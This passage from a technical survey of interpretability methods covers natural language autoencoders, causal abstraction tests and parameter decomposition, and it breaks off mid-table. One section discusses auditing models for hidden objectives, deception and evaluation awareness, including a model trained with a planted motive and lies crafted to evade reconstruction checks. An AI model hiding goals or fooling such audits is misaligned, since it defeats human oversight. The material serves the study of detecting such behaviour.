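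The loss also has the opposite fault, since a true and informative description can earn no reward. Lek and colleagues show this with four equally likely activations, each of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them. Because the reconstruction $u$ must also have length 1, its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu,$$

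where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. The average of left and right is zero, so the error is 2 whatever the reconstructor guesses. With no description at all, the average of the four directions is also zero and the error is again 2. The verbalizer therefore gains nothing by saying "horizontal".

The description would shorten a code for the activations. Picking one of four equally likely directions takes 2 bits, and picking one of the two that the description leaves takes 1. So in this case the text helps as measured by description length but not as measured by squared error.

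Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the text. Suppose the activation points right, at $(1, 0)$, and the noise moves it to a point midway between right and up. Without the text, the best guess is roughly the average of the two directions, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a squared error of $\tfrac12$. With the text, the reconstructor can exclude up, so it guesses close to $(1, 0)$ and the error is nearly zero.

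Flow-NLA repeats this at many noise levels and rewards the verbalizer for reducing the total error. Apart from a term that does not depend on the text, the reward is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description. In the example, "horizontal" adds about $\log 2$, or one bit, to the reward. Flow-NLA therefore comes closer than an ordinary NLA to measuring how many bits a description saves.

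| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, ordinary NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions had fewer unsupported claims, though most of their claims were still unsupported. They were about as useful for answering questions about the input, slightly worse for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a prompt, and better for the third. The four-direction example gives no reason to expect more truthful descriptions, since a false claim can also make an activation easier to predict. Lek and colleagues say that the new reward might still favour unsupported wording. They also warn that the two methods differed in other ways, so the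 change in reward may not account for the whole improvement.

### Training a model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed the target model instead of the reward. He first audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This figure is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected only 28% of topics that he knew the activation contained. Still, the result fits the view that reconstruction depends mostly on the general subject of a description.

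He then trained small NLAs on artificial texts in which he knew every fact. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements, which Dingeto calls private codes. When he used a second reconstructor trained without the verbalizer's output, the share of such statements that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements that had mattered to the original reconstructor still mattered to the second one. So the false statements worked mainly because they had acquired a meaning when the verbalizer and the original reconstructor were trained together.

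Dingeto's remedy is called RECAP. While the target model trains, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts about the text from one of its layers, such as whether certain words appear nearby. The model minimises

$$L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}},$$

where $L_{\text{language}}$ is its usual prediction loss, $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the classifiers' loss and $w$ sets the balance. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. An auditor can later train a new probe and use it to check what an NLA says about those facts.

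On the artificial texts, NLAs for models trained this way described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the improvement was partial. About 45% of the words the NLA attributed to the text were actually in it, up from 6% with ordinary training. The probe was much more reliable. Given a true claim and a false one, it ranked the true claim higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without RECAP.

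Dingeto also simulated someone who edits a description to include a lie while keeping its reconstruction score as high as possible. These edits removed about 87% of the penalty a lie normally causes. The probe still ranked true claims above the lies 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

This is good evidence that auditors can check individual claims, provided they choose the facts in advance and can influence the model's training. However, Dingeto says that RECAP shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses. When he replaced activations at the chosen layer, the model's behaviour barely changed. A claim can therefore pass this check even if the information it reports has no effect on the model's behaviour.

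### Hypotheses and the checks they need

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses rather than as claims proven by reconstruction. They pay most attention to themes that recur across several tokens, and they look for support from other methods. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, also showed an early calculation that outweighed the calculator's result.

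Šekrst and Geld think this is sound advice for ordinary behaviour, but they object that the checks are missing where people most need them. Auditors want NLAs to reveal hidden objectives, strategic deception and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it). In the audit of the secretly trained Haiku, the researchers could confirm the answer because they had planted the motive themselves, but nobody has a known answer to check against for a model in public use.

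To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the responses in which at least one token's description referred to a test. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark could change in the same ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that they cannot observe the model's belief, and recommend using their figures only to compare settings.

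The objection is stronger against the word "belief" than against causal claims. Auditors may not know a model's objective, but they can still change its internal states and watch what it does. Šekrst and Geld's own proposal relies on this:

1. Edit a clause that says what the state does, and run the reconstructor on both versions of the text.
2. If the reconstruction doesn't change, mark the clause as unverified, because the score gives it no support.
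3. If the reconstruction does change, steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

For example, auditors could change "this is a safety test" to "this is a real user" and see whether the model becomes more willing to do something harmful. Šekrst and Geld also propose reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, so that readers can see which claims the reconstruction score supports.

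### What a successful edit proves

If editing a description changes the model's output as predicted, the reconstructor has turned the edited words into a direction that affects the model's later layers. This is causal evidence that no reconstruction score could provide, but it doesn't show that the original description was right about what the model was doing.

One reason is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' formula gives the steering vector a length of $\alpha\lVert h\rVert$, however small the change in the reconstruction, $\Delta$. Suppose activations have length 1 and an edit changes the reconstruction by only 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the steering vector is 50 times as long as that change. A clause that contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction could therefore produce a strong effect, so researchers need to report the size of the change in the reconstruction as well as the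 success of the steering.

A large push can also create a state that the model would never reach by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on the couplet by replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. They suggest that Opus's plan may matter more at another layer or be spread across several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The steering result for Opus is compatible with all of these explanations, so it doesn't show that the model's plan was stored mainly in the activation that the NLA described.

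Steering also doesn't establish what the state represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the change from even to odd numbers as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might instead represent the instructions in the prompt, or a tendency towards a particular kind of output. The same steering would shift the output in the same direction in all three cases.

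To narrow this down, researchers could use an interchange intervention, copying in the activation from a prompt that does penalise even numbers, which would avoid the artificial push. They could then ask the model which numbers earn a reward. The swap should change that answer too if the state represents the reward, but not if it is only a tendency to write odd numbers.

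## Causal tests that any network can pass

Copying an activation from another prompt avoids the artificial push of steering, but researchers still have to choose which part of the activation to copy. That choice is part of the alignment map, and a flexible enough map can produce the right outcome by itself. In the small circuit that computes left equality but never uses it, a map with a single multiplication made the equality algorithm pass the interchange test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves that task.

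So the causal standard has a problem similar to the one with idle summaries. A hypothesis can correctly predict the result of every swap without explaining anything about how the network gets its answers.

### The theorem

The theorem covers interchange interventions, in which every copied value comes from some input. It says that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, under some alignment map, if five conditions hold:

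1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes the later layers give that output.
4. The network is big enough for each variable in the algorithm to have its own neuron, in an order that matches the algorithm's, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
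5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most other language models, meet the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail if a model's last layer is unable to make some tokens the most likely, but earlier research found that this seldom happens in practice. None of the conditions concerns how the network reaches its answers.

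A simplified version of the proof shows why no such condition is needed. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the possible inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because no two inputs share an activation, a map can send the activation for input $n$ to the pair $(n, n)$. We assign the first coordinate to the variable $E_1$, which records whether the left pair is equal, and leave the second unassigned. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so the first alone determines the value of $E_1$.

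Now let the base be input 3 and the source be input 7. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives $(7, 3)$. No input produces this pair, so we can decide which activation it stands for. We work out what the algorithm predicts when $E_1$ comes from input 7 and everything else comes from input 3, then choose an activation that makes the later layers give that answer. When a researcher swaps the coordinate and converts the pair back to an activation, the network gives the predicted answer.

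The third condition provides one activation for each answer. A small change in that activation makes only a small change in the output, so all the activations close to it give the same answer. There are infinitely many of these, so every pair of inputs can have its own. Repeating the construction layer by layer handles algorithms with more variables.

The network only keeps its inputs distinct and produces each answer from some activation. The map contains all the steps of the algorithm. If a researcher swaps nothing, the map and its inverse cancel and the network gives its own answer, which is why the theorem requires a network that solves the task.

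With no limit on the map, then, passing the test shows little more than that the layer still contains the relevant information, which a probe could have shown. An algorithm can still fail if the layer has lost that information. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the first layer keeps only the differences between objects, so it has the same activation for $(1,1,2,3)$ and $(5,5,2,3)$. Suppose an algorithm stores the first object in this layer and compares it with the second object later. Under this algorithm, copying the first object from $(5,5,2,3)$ into the base input $(1,1,2,3)$ should change the answer from False to True. But the two activations are identical, so the swap changes nothing in the network, whatever map we use.

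### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps from data, using three kinds:

- identity maps, which assign whole neurons to variables
- linear maps, which rotate or reflect the axes, as in distributed alignment search (DAS)
- reversible networks, which split an activation into halves and alternately add to each half something computed from the other, so that subtraction undoes every step

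They first trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on the hierarchical equality task, where each object was a list of four numbers. It got more than 99% of answers right. They then trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 10,000 new ones.

Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fit much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher might take this as evidence about where the network stores the two equalities and where it combines them. With reversible networks, the score was almost perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence disappeared.

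The researchers also tested untrained networks with random weights. With the most complex reversible network as the map, IIA still exceeded 80% at the first layer in the best of five runs. The random networks had no method for solving the task, so the map could not have found one. It had learned from the algorithm's answers how to move a random network's outputs towards them.

The next test used Pythia models and the kind of sentence that Munigety used with GPT-2, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second in its one internal variable, then outputs the other name. Here the giver was named second, so the answer is "Mary". If a researcher copies in the variable's value from a sentence where the giver was named first, the algorithm predicts "John".

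| Pythia model | Learns the task in training | IIA before training | IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M weights | No | Near perfect | Lower |
| 160M and 410M weights | Yes | Near perfect | Near perfect |

All these scores come from reversible networks at a middle layer. Untrained models, which can't complete any sentence, passed at every size. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do this task, but the alignment was less accurate than with the untrained versions. They suggest that activations in small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which would make it harder to separate inputs with the map.

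Such a model can't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the algorithm is not a true abstraction of it. The model can still score well because IIA measures accuracy after swaps, and the map can introduce the right answer during a swap. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy beside its IIA would reveal the mismatch.

Results from different stages of training are more encouraging for causal abstraction. The 410M model began to do the task at about training step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before the model was trained. One with four layers did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy. So training seems to make the variable easier to reach, and the simplest map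 that works provides information that a powerful map's IIA does not.

### The algorithm that did not fit

One result seems to go against the theorem. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality that copies the first object into its only internal variable and then works out the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50% for all three kinds of map, which is about chance on a true-or-false task.

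The hand-built network would fail here because it discards the first object, but the trained network apparently keeps it. Among 1.28 million random inputs, the researchers found no two that produced the same activation, and ten repetitions gave the same result.

They then checked whether the map could fit its own training data. With 1.28 million training examples, its IIA on those examples was no higher than 55%, but with 1,000 it exceeded 99%. This suggests that the reversible network was too small for the complicated function that the theorem requires, and could only memorise a small set of examples.

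Distances between activations support the same conclusion. Among the raw inputs, the closest pairs with different equality values were about twice as far apart as the closest pairs with the same values. By the third layer the ratio was roughly 45, although the distances varied a lot between runs. The network had moved inputs with the same equality values close together, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. In the third layer, some maps partially fitted this algorithm during the first half of training, but the fit then weakened.

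A flexible map that can be trained in practice therefore doesn't make every algorithm pass. It favours algorithms whose variables the network keeps far apart. Equality values fitted while the first object did not, which is some evidence about what the network keeps distinct. However, a random network can keep equality values distinct enough to score 80%.

### The dilemma, and a linear illusion

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing when a network passes the test. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. They had the same argument about probes and tried several remedies, including description length, but did not settle it.

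Even a linear map can mislead. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda argued in 2024 that swapping along a direction can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, when the direction is not what normally controls that behaviour. A network with three neurons is enough to show the effect. Its input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and it computes

$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = 0,\qquad h_3 = x,\qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

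The output does not depend on $h_1$. It would change if $h_2$ changed, but $h_2$ is always 0. So the network answers correctly because of $h_3$ alone. The table shows a base input with $x = 1$ and a source input with $x = -1$.

| What we copy from the source | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
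| The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Copying $h_1$ or $h_2$ doesn't change the output, but copying the direction halfway between them flips it, as it would if the algorithm stored $x$ there. The source's value of $h_1$ shifts the activation along this direction, which moves $h_2$ away from 0. The halfway direction scores 100%, the same as $h_3$, so DAS could return either.

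The copied value and the values left in place each occur on some input, but together they make an activation that no input produces. Researchers can't ban such combinations, because the method separates one variable from another by testing new combinations. They can, however, check whether the network needs $h_1$ and $h_2$ by deleting both. Every ordinary answer stays the same, so the network's answers can't depend on a variable stored there.

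Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 to the earlier paper, which Geiger also co-wrote. They argued that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causation. The definition does matter. The halfway direction carries $x$, and changing it changes the output, so it has a causal effect on an interventionist view. Someone who only wants to control the network could use this direction, but it doesn't explain how the network normally gets from $x$ to its answer.

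### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can pass even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation of a fixed behaviour. They trained tiny networks on logical functions so that they could test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

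Méloux and colleagues followed two common strategies for explaining how a network computes XOR. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons as logic gates. Many different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and each had many valid interpretations. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms, and each achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at several places in the network.

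Some of this variety is harmless. If a neuron is high exactly when $A$ and $B$ are both true, we can label its high state "true" and call it an AND gate, or label it "false" and call it a NAND gate. The two labels give different circuits but describe the same neuron. Likewise, if a network computes a variable in one layer and copies it to the next, the variable is in both places.

The network that stores its answer twice, as $u_1$ and $u_2$, is harder to dismiss. It contains two circuits that share no internal neurons, and each gives the right answers without the other. An explanation that describes only one would pass the circuit test but leave out half of what the network does.

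XOR is also a very easy test to pass because its four possible inputs give each variable only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Larger tasks give a wrong hypothesis more chances to fail, and we can't infer from this experiment how many rival hypotheses would pass in a language model. But it does show that restricting maps to neurons, which is even stricter than restricting them to linear functions, doesn't guarantee a single answer.

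Méloux and colleagues discuss whether we should want a single explanation. They trace the expectation partly to psychology, since people prefer one coherent account and dislike open questions, and they cite Kitcher, among others, on the appeal of unified explanations. A pragmatist could accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network's behaviour. This works for claims about the effects of particular swaps, because two such claims about different neurons can both be true. But an auditor who wants to know which method a network uses can't accept both "it checks $A$ or $B$ first" and "it checks $A$ without $B$ first". For people who need one answer, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

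### Inputs that always agree

A hypothesis can also pass because of the inputs researchers test it on. Suppose a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ copies $x_1$ to an internal variable $x_3$ and copies $x_3$ to the output, while $x_2$ has no effect on the output. We test the network only on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

Suppose a simple model has three variables in a chain, in which $Y_1$ determines $Y_2$ and $Y_2$ determines $Y_3$. We match $Y_2$ to $x_3$ and $Y_3$ to the output, but match $Y_1$ to the wrong input, $x_2$. On both permitted inputs, every variable has the value that the model predicts. Interventions on the internal variable don't reveal the mistake. When the input is $(0,0)$, setting $x_3$ to 1 makes the output 1, just as setting $Y_2$ to 1 makes $Y_3$ equal to 1. The simple model passes even though it represents the output as coming from $x_2$.

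The input $(1,0)$ would expose the mistake, because the network would output 1 and the model would predict 0. This is the barometer problem again, except that the test's rules forbid the experiment that would solve it. Something similar can happen when researchers write all their test sentences from one template. If the giver in every sentence is also the last person named, no swap between those sentences can show whether the network uses the giver's role or word order.

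One answer is that an explanation should state the conditions under which it holds. This one would then read "the output equals $x_2$ whenever $x_1 = x_2$", and its predictions would be correct. Many useful explanations hold only for typical inputs, and we wouldn't want to reject them all because someone could construct an exception. But adding the condition doesn't make it true that the network gets its answer from $x_2$, even on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

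Passing a causal test on a finite set of inputs cannot fully establish that an explanation holds on other inputs. For any such set, there could be another network that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on one more. Researchers need assumptions about what kinds of networks result from training to rule such networks out.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most direct response to the theorem is to forbid the maps it depends on. The proof needs a map that can send each new combination of coordinates wherever we like, which a rotation can't do.

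This restriction is partly a preference for simple maps, but the way networks compute also supports it. A layer usually starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use a variable that has its own direction. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, describe a similar argument from neuroscience, where researchers treat a linear readout as a reasonable sign that another part of the brain could use the information. Some neuroscientists think even arbitrary linear maps are too permissive.

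Linearity is a claim about how networks store information, so a test that assumes linearity can't also confirm it. Sutter and colleagues considered comparing different kinds of map. In the 410M Pythia results, the linear score followed the model's own ability more closely, which might suggest that the model stores the variable linearly. They say they share this intuition but can't justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

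It is unclear how much a restriction to linear maps would miss. Language models appear to place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Sutter and colleagues list both as evidence that models store some information non-linearly, while Geiger and colleagues treat the days of the week as a multidimensional linear feature. The second description seems better for choosing a map, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and a swap can then replace a whole day at once.

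So for language models, a linear restriction blocks the theorem's construction and may give up little. It doesn't solve the problems shown by the three-neuron network, the rival explanations of XOR or the inputs that always agree, because those problems need only neurons or simple directions.

### Testing on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. It relies on complete knowledge of the network and of every input. Researchers already test maps on inputs not used in training, but the usual test isn't strict enough. The high scores on random networks came from interventions that the maps had not seen in training, so those maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map for the Pythia task on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. This suggests that the map had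 learned about particular names instead of finding a variable that records who gave something to whom.

A harder split of the data is therefore one of the most useful replies. It also helps when input variables always agree in the original data, as long as the new data includes cases where they differ. However, someone has to decide which differences matter. A map that works for new names might fail for new verbs, longer sentences or another language. Each failure would narrow the range of inputs the explanation covers, but would not necessarily make it false.

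A failure is also stronger evidence against the map than against the algorithm. The model might have a general variable for the giver that a better map would have found, even though the map learned by DAS or a reversible network relied on a shortcut. To argue that the model doesn't use the algorithm, researchers would have to try many maps and explain why none of them worked.

In practice, testing on new inputs tends to favour simple maps, because complex ones have more ways to fit their training examples. Simplicity then doesn't need a separate defence, since any advantage it has will show up as better predictions. The test doesn't require simplicity, so a complex map that kept predicting correctly on new kinds of input would also pass.

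### Comparing with untrained networks

Another reply is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights and measure how much better the trained network does. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies had found above-chance scores on random models. In 2024, Arora and colleagues applied a related control to causal methods, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's test of how well a probe can learn meaningless labels.

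On the Pythia task, comparing trained and untrained models gives the right result for the small models. A trained 31M model scored lower than its untrained version, so its score is no evidence that it learned the algorithm. But the comparison also gives no evidence that the 410M model learned it, even though that model does the task well. When the test uses an eight-layer reversible network, the trained and untrained versions both score almost 100%. The comparison can therefore show that a test is uninformative, but adding it doesn't make the test informative.

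Comparing trained and untrained scores is more useful for choosing the map. For the 410M model, the gap between these scores is largest for linear maps and shrinks as the maps become more powerful. Researchers could choose the kind of map with the largest gap before testing their hypothesis on other tasks. They would usually choose simpler maps, but only because those maps better distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

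Random networks are an imperfect baseline, because training can discard information that random weights preserve. The trained network for hierarchical equality learned to represent inputs that differed only in their objects more similarly, which made the first-object algorithm harder to fit. A trained network could therefore score below a random one because it has learned to ignore what doesn't matter. Comparing against a random network also doesn't help determine which of two directions produces the answers in the three-neuron network.

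### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues accept the result but deny that it refutes their account. They read it as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's objection, one that holds even under Chalmers's causal requirement if the mapping is unrestricted.

They point out that a pure interventionist has no grounds to object to the strange maps. A map from the theorem gives a researcher perfect control of the network in the algorithm's terms, including the ability to change one variable while leaving the others alone. To exclude it, we would have to appeal to something else, such as an independent theory of what internal states represent, or the idea that some ways of dividing up a system are more natural than others.

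Geiger and colleagues suggest that the theorem might be good news, since its proof shows how to control a network in the terms of any algorithm we like. They also take comfort from the difficulty of finding the maps, and say that even reversible networks with many layers failed to learn them. That is true of the first-object algorithm, but reversible networks did learn maps for the equality algorithms and for the Pythia task, including on untrained models, so the difficulty is less reassuring than they imply.

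Their main reply relies on their distinction between implementation and good explanation. They find it hard to see what more than a causal match we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment. But we nearly always want more, because we have observed only a sample of what the network does, we want to know how further training will change it, and our idea of the task is often vague. They think an algorithm is a good guide for these purposes only if its variables correspond to states native to the way the system works.

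The example of moving from shapes to arrows shows what "native" could mean in practice. If a network has a general state for "these two are the same", matching arrows should produce it too. A map built from a numbered list of inputs has no entry for arrows, so it can't predict the network's response to them. Researchers can test this difference by observing what the network does with new inputs.

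Geiger and colleagues don't require native states to be linear. They cite 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues on more complex shapes that arise naturally inside models. They expect the right limits on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. This is more flexible than allowing only rotations, but researchers need to learn how a kind of system stores information before they can say which maps to allow.

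The problem with this position is that if every sufficiently large network that solves hierarchical equality implements every algorithm for it, then learning that a network implements the obvious algorithm tells us nothing we didn't know from its answers. It is informative to claim that this algorithm, under this map, will predict what the network does next. If simpler algorithms predict better, simplicity is a guide to prediction instead of a separate virtue. Whether they do depends on how networks learn, and can't be determined from a perfect score on the interchange test.

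## Counting the length of the mechanism

A perfect interchange score can be due entirely to the alignment map, and a short, accurate summary can describe things the network doesn't use, so it is natural to require both brevity and causal accuracy. Salmon thought that a causal explanation and a unifying one could both be true of the same event, but his view gives no way to choose between a shorter explanation and one that predicts interventions better.

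### Paying for the map

The most direct way to combine the two standards is to use a two-part code for the network's outputs after interchange interventions, and to count the alignment map as part of the hypothesis. The total length is

$$L(\text{algorithm}) + L(\text{map}) + L(\text{outputs under interventions} \mid \text{algorithm, map}).$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A network for hierarchical equality has a layer of 16 neurons, and we want to know whether it stores one variable, left equality. A linear map needs one direction, which takes 15 numbers, or 105 bits at 7 bits each. It predicts 95% of 10,000 interventions correctly. A reversible network with 1,000 weights takes 7,000 bits and predicts 99% correctly. If a share $e$ of the true-or-false predictions is wrong, correcting them takes about $-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits per intervention.

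| | Linear map | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Bits for the algorithm | 50 | 50 |
| Bits for the map | 105 | 7,000 |
| Bits for the errors | 2,864 | 808 |
| Total | 3,019 | 7,858 |

The reversible network is more accurate, but its total is much larger because its extra weights take far more bits than they save in corrections. Both totals are below the 10,000 bits needed to send the outputs directly if True and False are equally common.

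This result depends on several choices about the code. If the reversible network works just as well with 2 bits per weight, its total falls to 2,858 bits, the lowest of the totals compared. If the sender and receiver already share a library of ten trained maps, naming one takes less than 4 bits, and the length of the map hardly affects the total.

The number of interventions matters most. The reversible network saves about 0.2 bits per intervention, so it gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 33,500 of them. In most uses of MDL the data are limited, but here researchers can generate as many interventions as they like. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on 1.28 million. At that number, even the 80% accuracy they reached on a random network would save enough bits to offset the length of a map with about 50,000 weights. Description length could then favour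 the claim that an untrained network computes equality. The test would still need a comparison with untrained networks, and a rule against counting thousands of near-identical interventions as separate evidence.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids a separate map by building the explanation from the network's own weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD is based on the idea that a network doesn't need all its weights on every input. If a network has learned that the sky is blue, we should be able to delete the part of its weights that stores this fact without affecting its answers on other subjects, even if that part is spread over many neurons and layers.

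APD represents the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which assigns a number to every weight. Training gives the components three properties:

1. They add up to the original weights. The penalty is the average squared difference between the original weights $\theta^*$ and the sum $\sum_c P_c$ of the components.
2. Few of them are needed for any one input. APD estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the $k$ components with the largest estimates, and runs the network with only those. The penalty is the difference between this output and the original.
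3. Each is simple, which here means that its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output.

The first requirement limits feature splitting. The number of components can't grow as freely as the number of entries in an SAE's dictionary, because the components must still add up to the same weights. If a layer applies one linear map to every input, the best decomposition should contain one component for that map, however many components the method is allowed to use.

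The developers tested APD on small networks where they thought they knew the right answer. One network carries 5 features through a layer of 2 numbers, using one column of its weight matrix for each feature. APD found a component for each column. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too short. In a network with 40 features and 10 numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short.

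A harder network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, each of the form $y = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. APD found one component for each function, even though the network spread each function over several neurons. To check this, the developers deleted half the components at a time. The output barely changed if they kept the component for the active function, and usually changed a lot if they deleted it. Some components also partly computed a second function, so deleting them sometimes caused errors in that function too.

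### Whether attributions are causal tests

APD estimates a component's effect from a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the component changes very slightly. This can differ greatly from the effect of removing the component. Suppose an output equals a component's contribution, capped at 1, and the contribution is 2. A slight change has no effect, so the gradient is 0, but removing the component reduces the output from 1 to 0. APD's developers acknowledge that gradients only approximate the effects of deletion and can become unreliable in attention layers, which set how much weight each earlier token gets.

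APD's attributions aren't causal tests, but APD does perform one when it runs the network with only the chosen components, which is an intervention on the weights. However, it tests only one deletion for each input, removing all the other components together. If two components contribute $+5$ and $-5$ to the output, removing both changes nothing, so APD could treat both as unused, even though removing either alone would change the output by 5.

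Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradients with random deletions. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A separate learned function gives each one a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can keep any fraction of its strength. Training penalises both high importance and any change in the output. If the $+5$ and $-5$ pair both had importance 0, random weakening would change the output by about 1.7 on average, so training would push their importance up.

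SPD recovered the columns of the first toy network with almost no error in direction, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. Its results differed from APD's on the network with 100 functions. APD had split the matrix that writes the neurons' results into 100 parts, one for each function. In SPD's decomposition, the network uses this matrix as a single 50-dimensional part. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the APD result was wrong, probably because they had chosen a poor value for $k$. The network's designers could expect to know the answer for a network this simple, but a decomposition that looked successful under APD failed a stricter causal test.

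### A language model taken apart

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied the approach to a small four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Random deletions may miss a rare combination that ruins the output, so its method, VPD, also searches for the most damaging combination. The search can weaken only subcomponents that the method has marked as unimportant for the input being tested.

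The extra test rules out an absurd decomposition that random or complete deletion might allow. Someone could create a separate component for every training input, choosing its weights so that it gives the right output by itself, and add one more component to make the total equal the original weights. If we always deleted every unused component completely, this lookup table would perform perfectly with one component per input. It fails when the search can try any combination, because components left in place would interfere with one another.

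VPD found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text when it used different parts of the decomposition, and compared each result with the model's progress during its original training.

| Weights used | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Share of original training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
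| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
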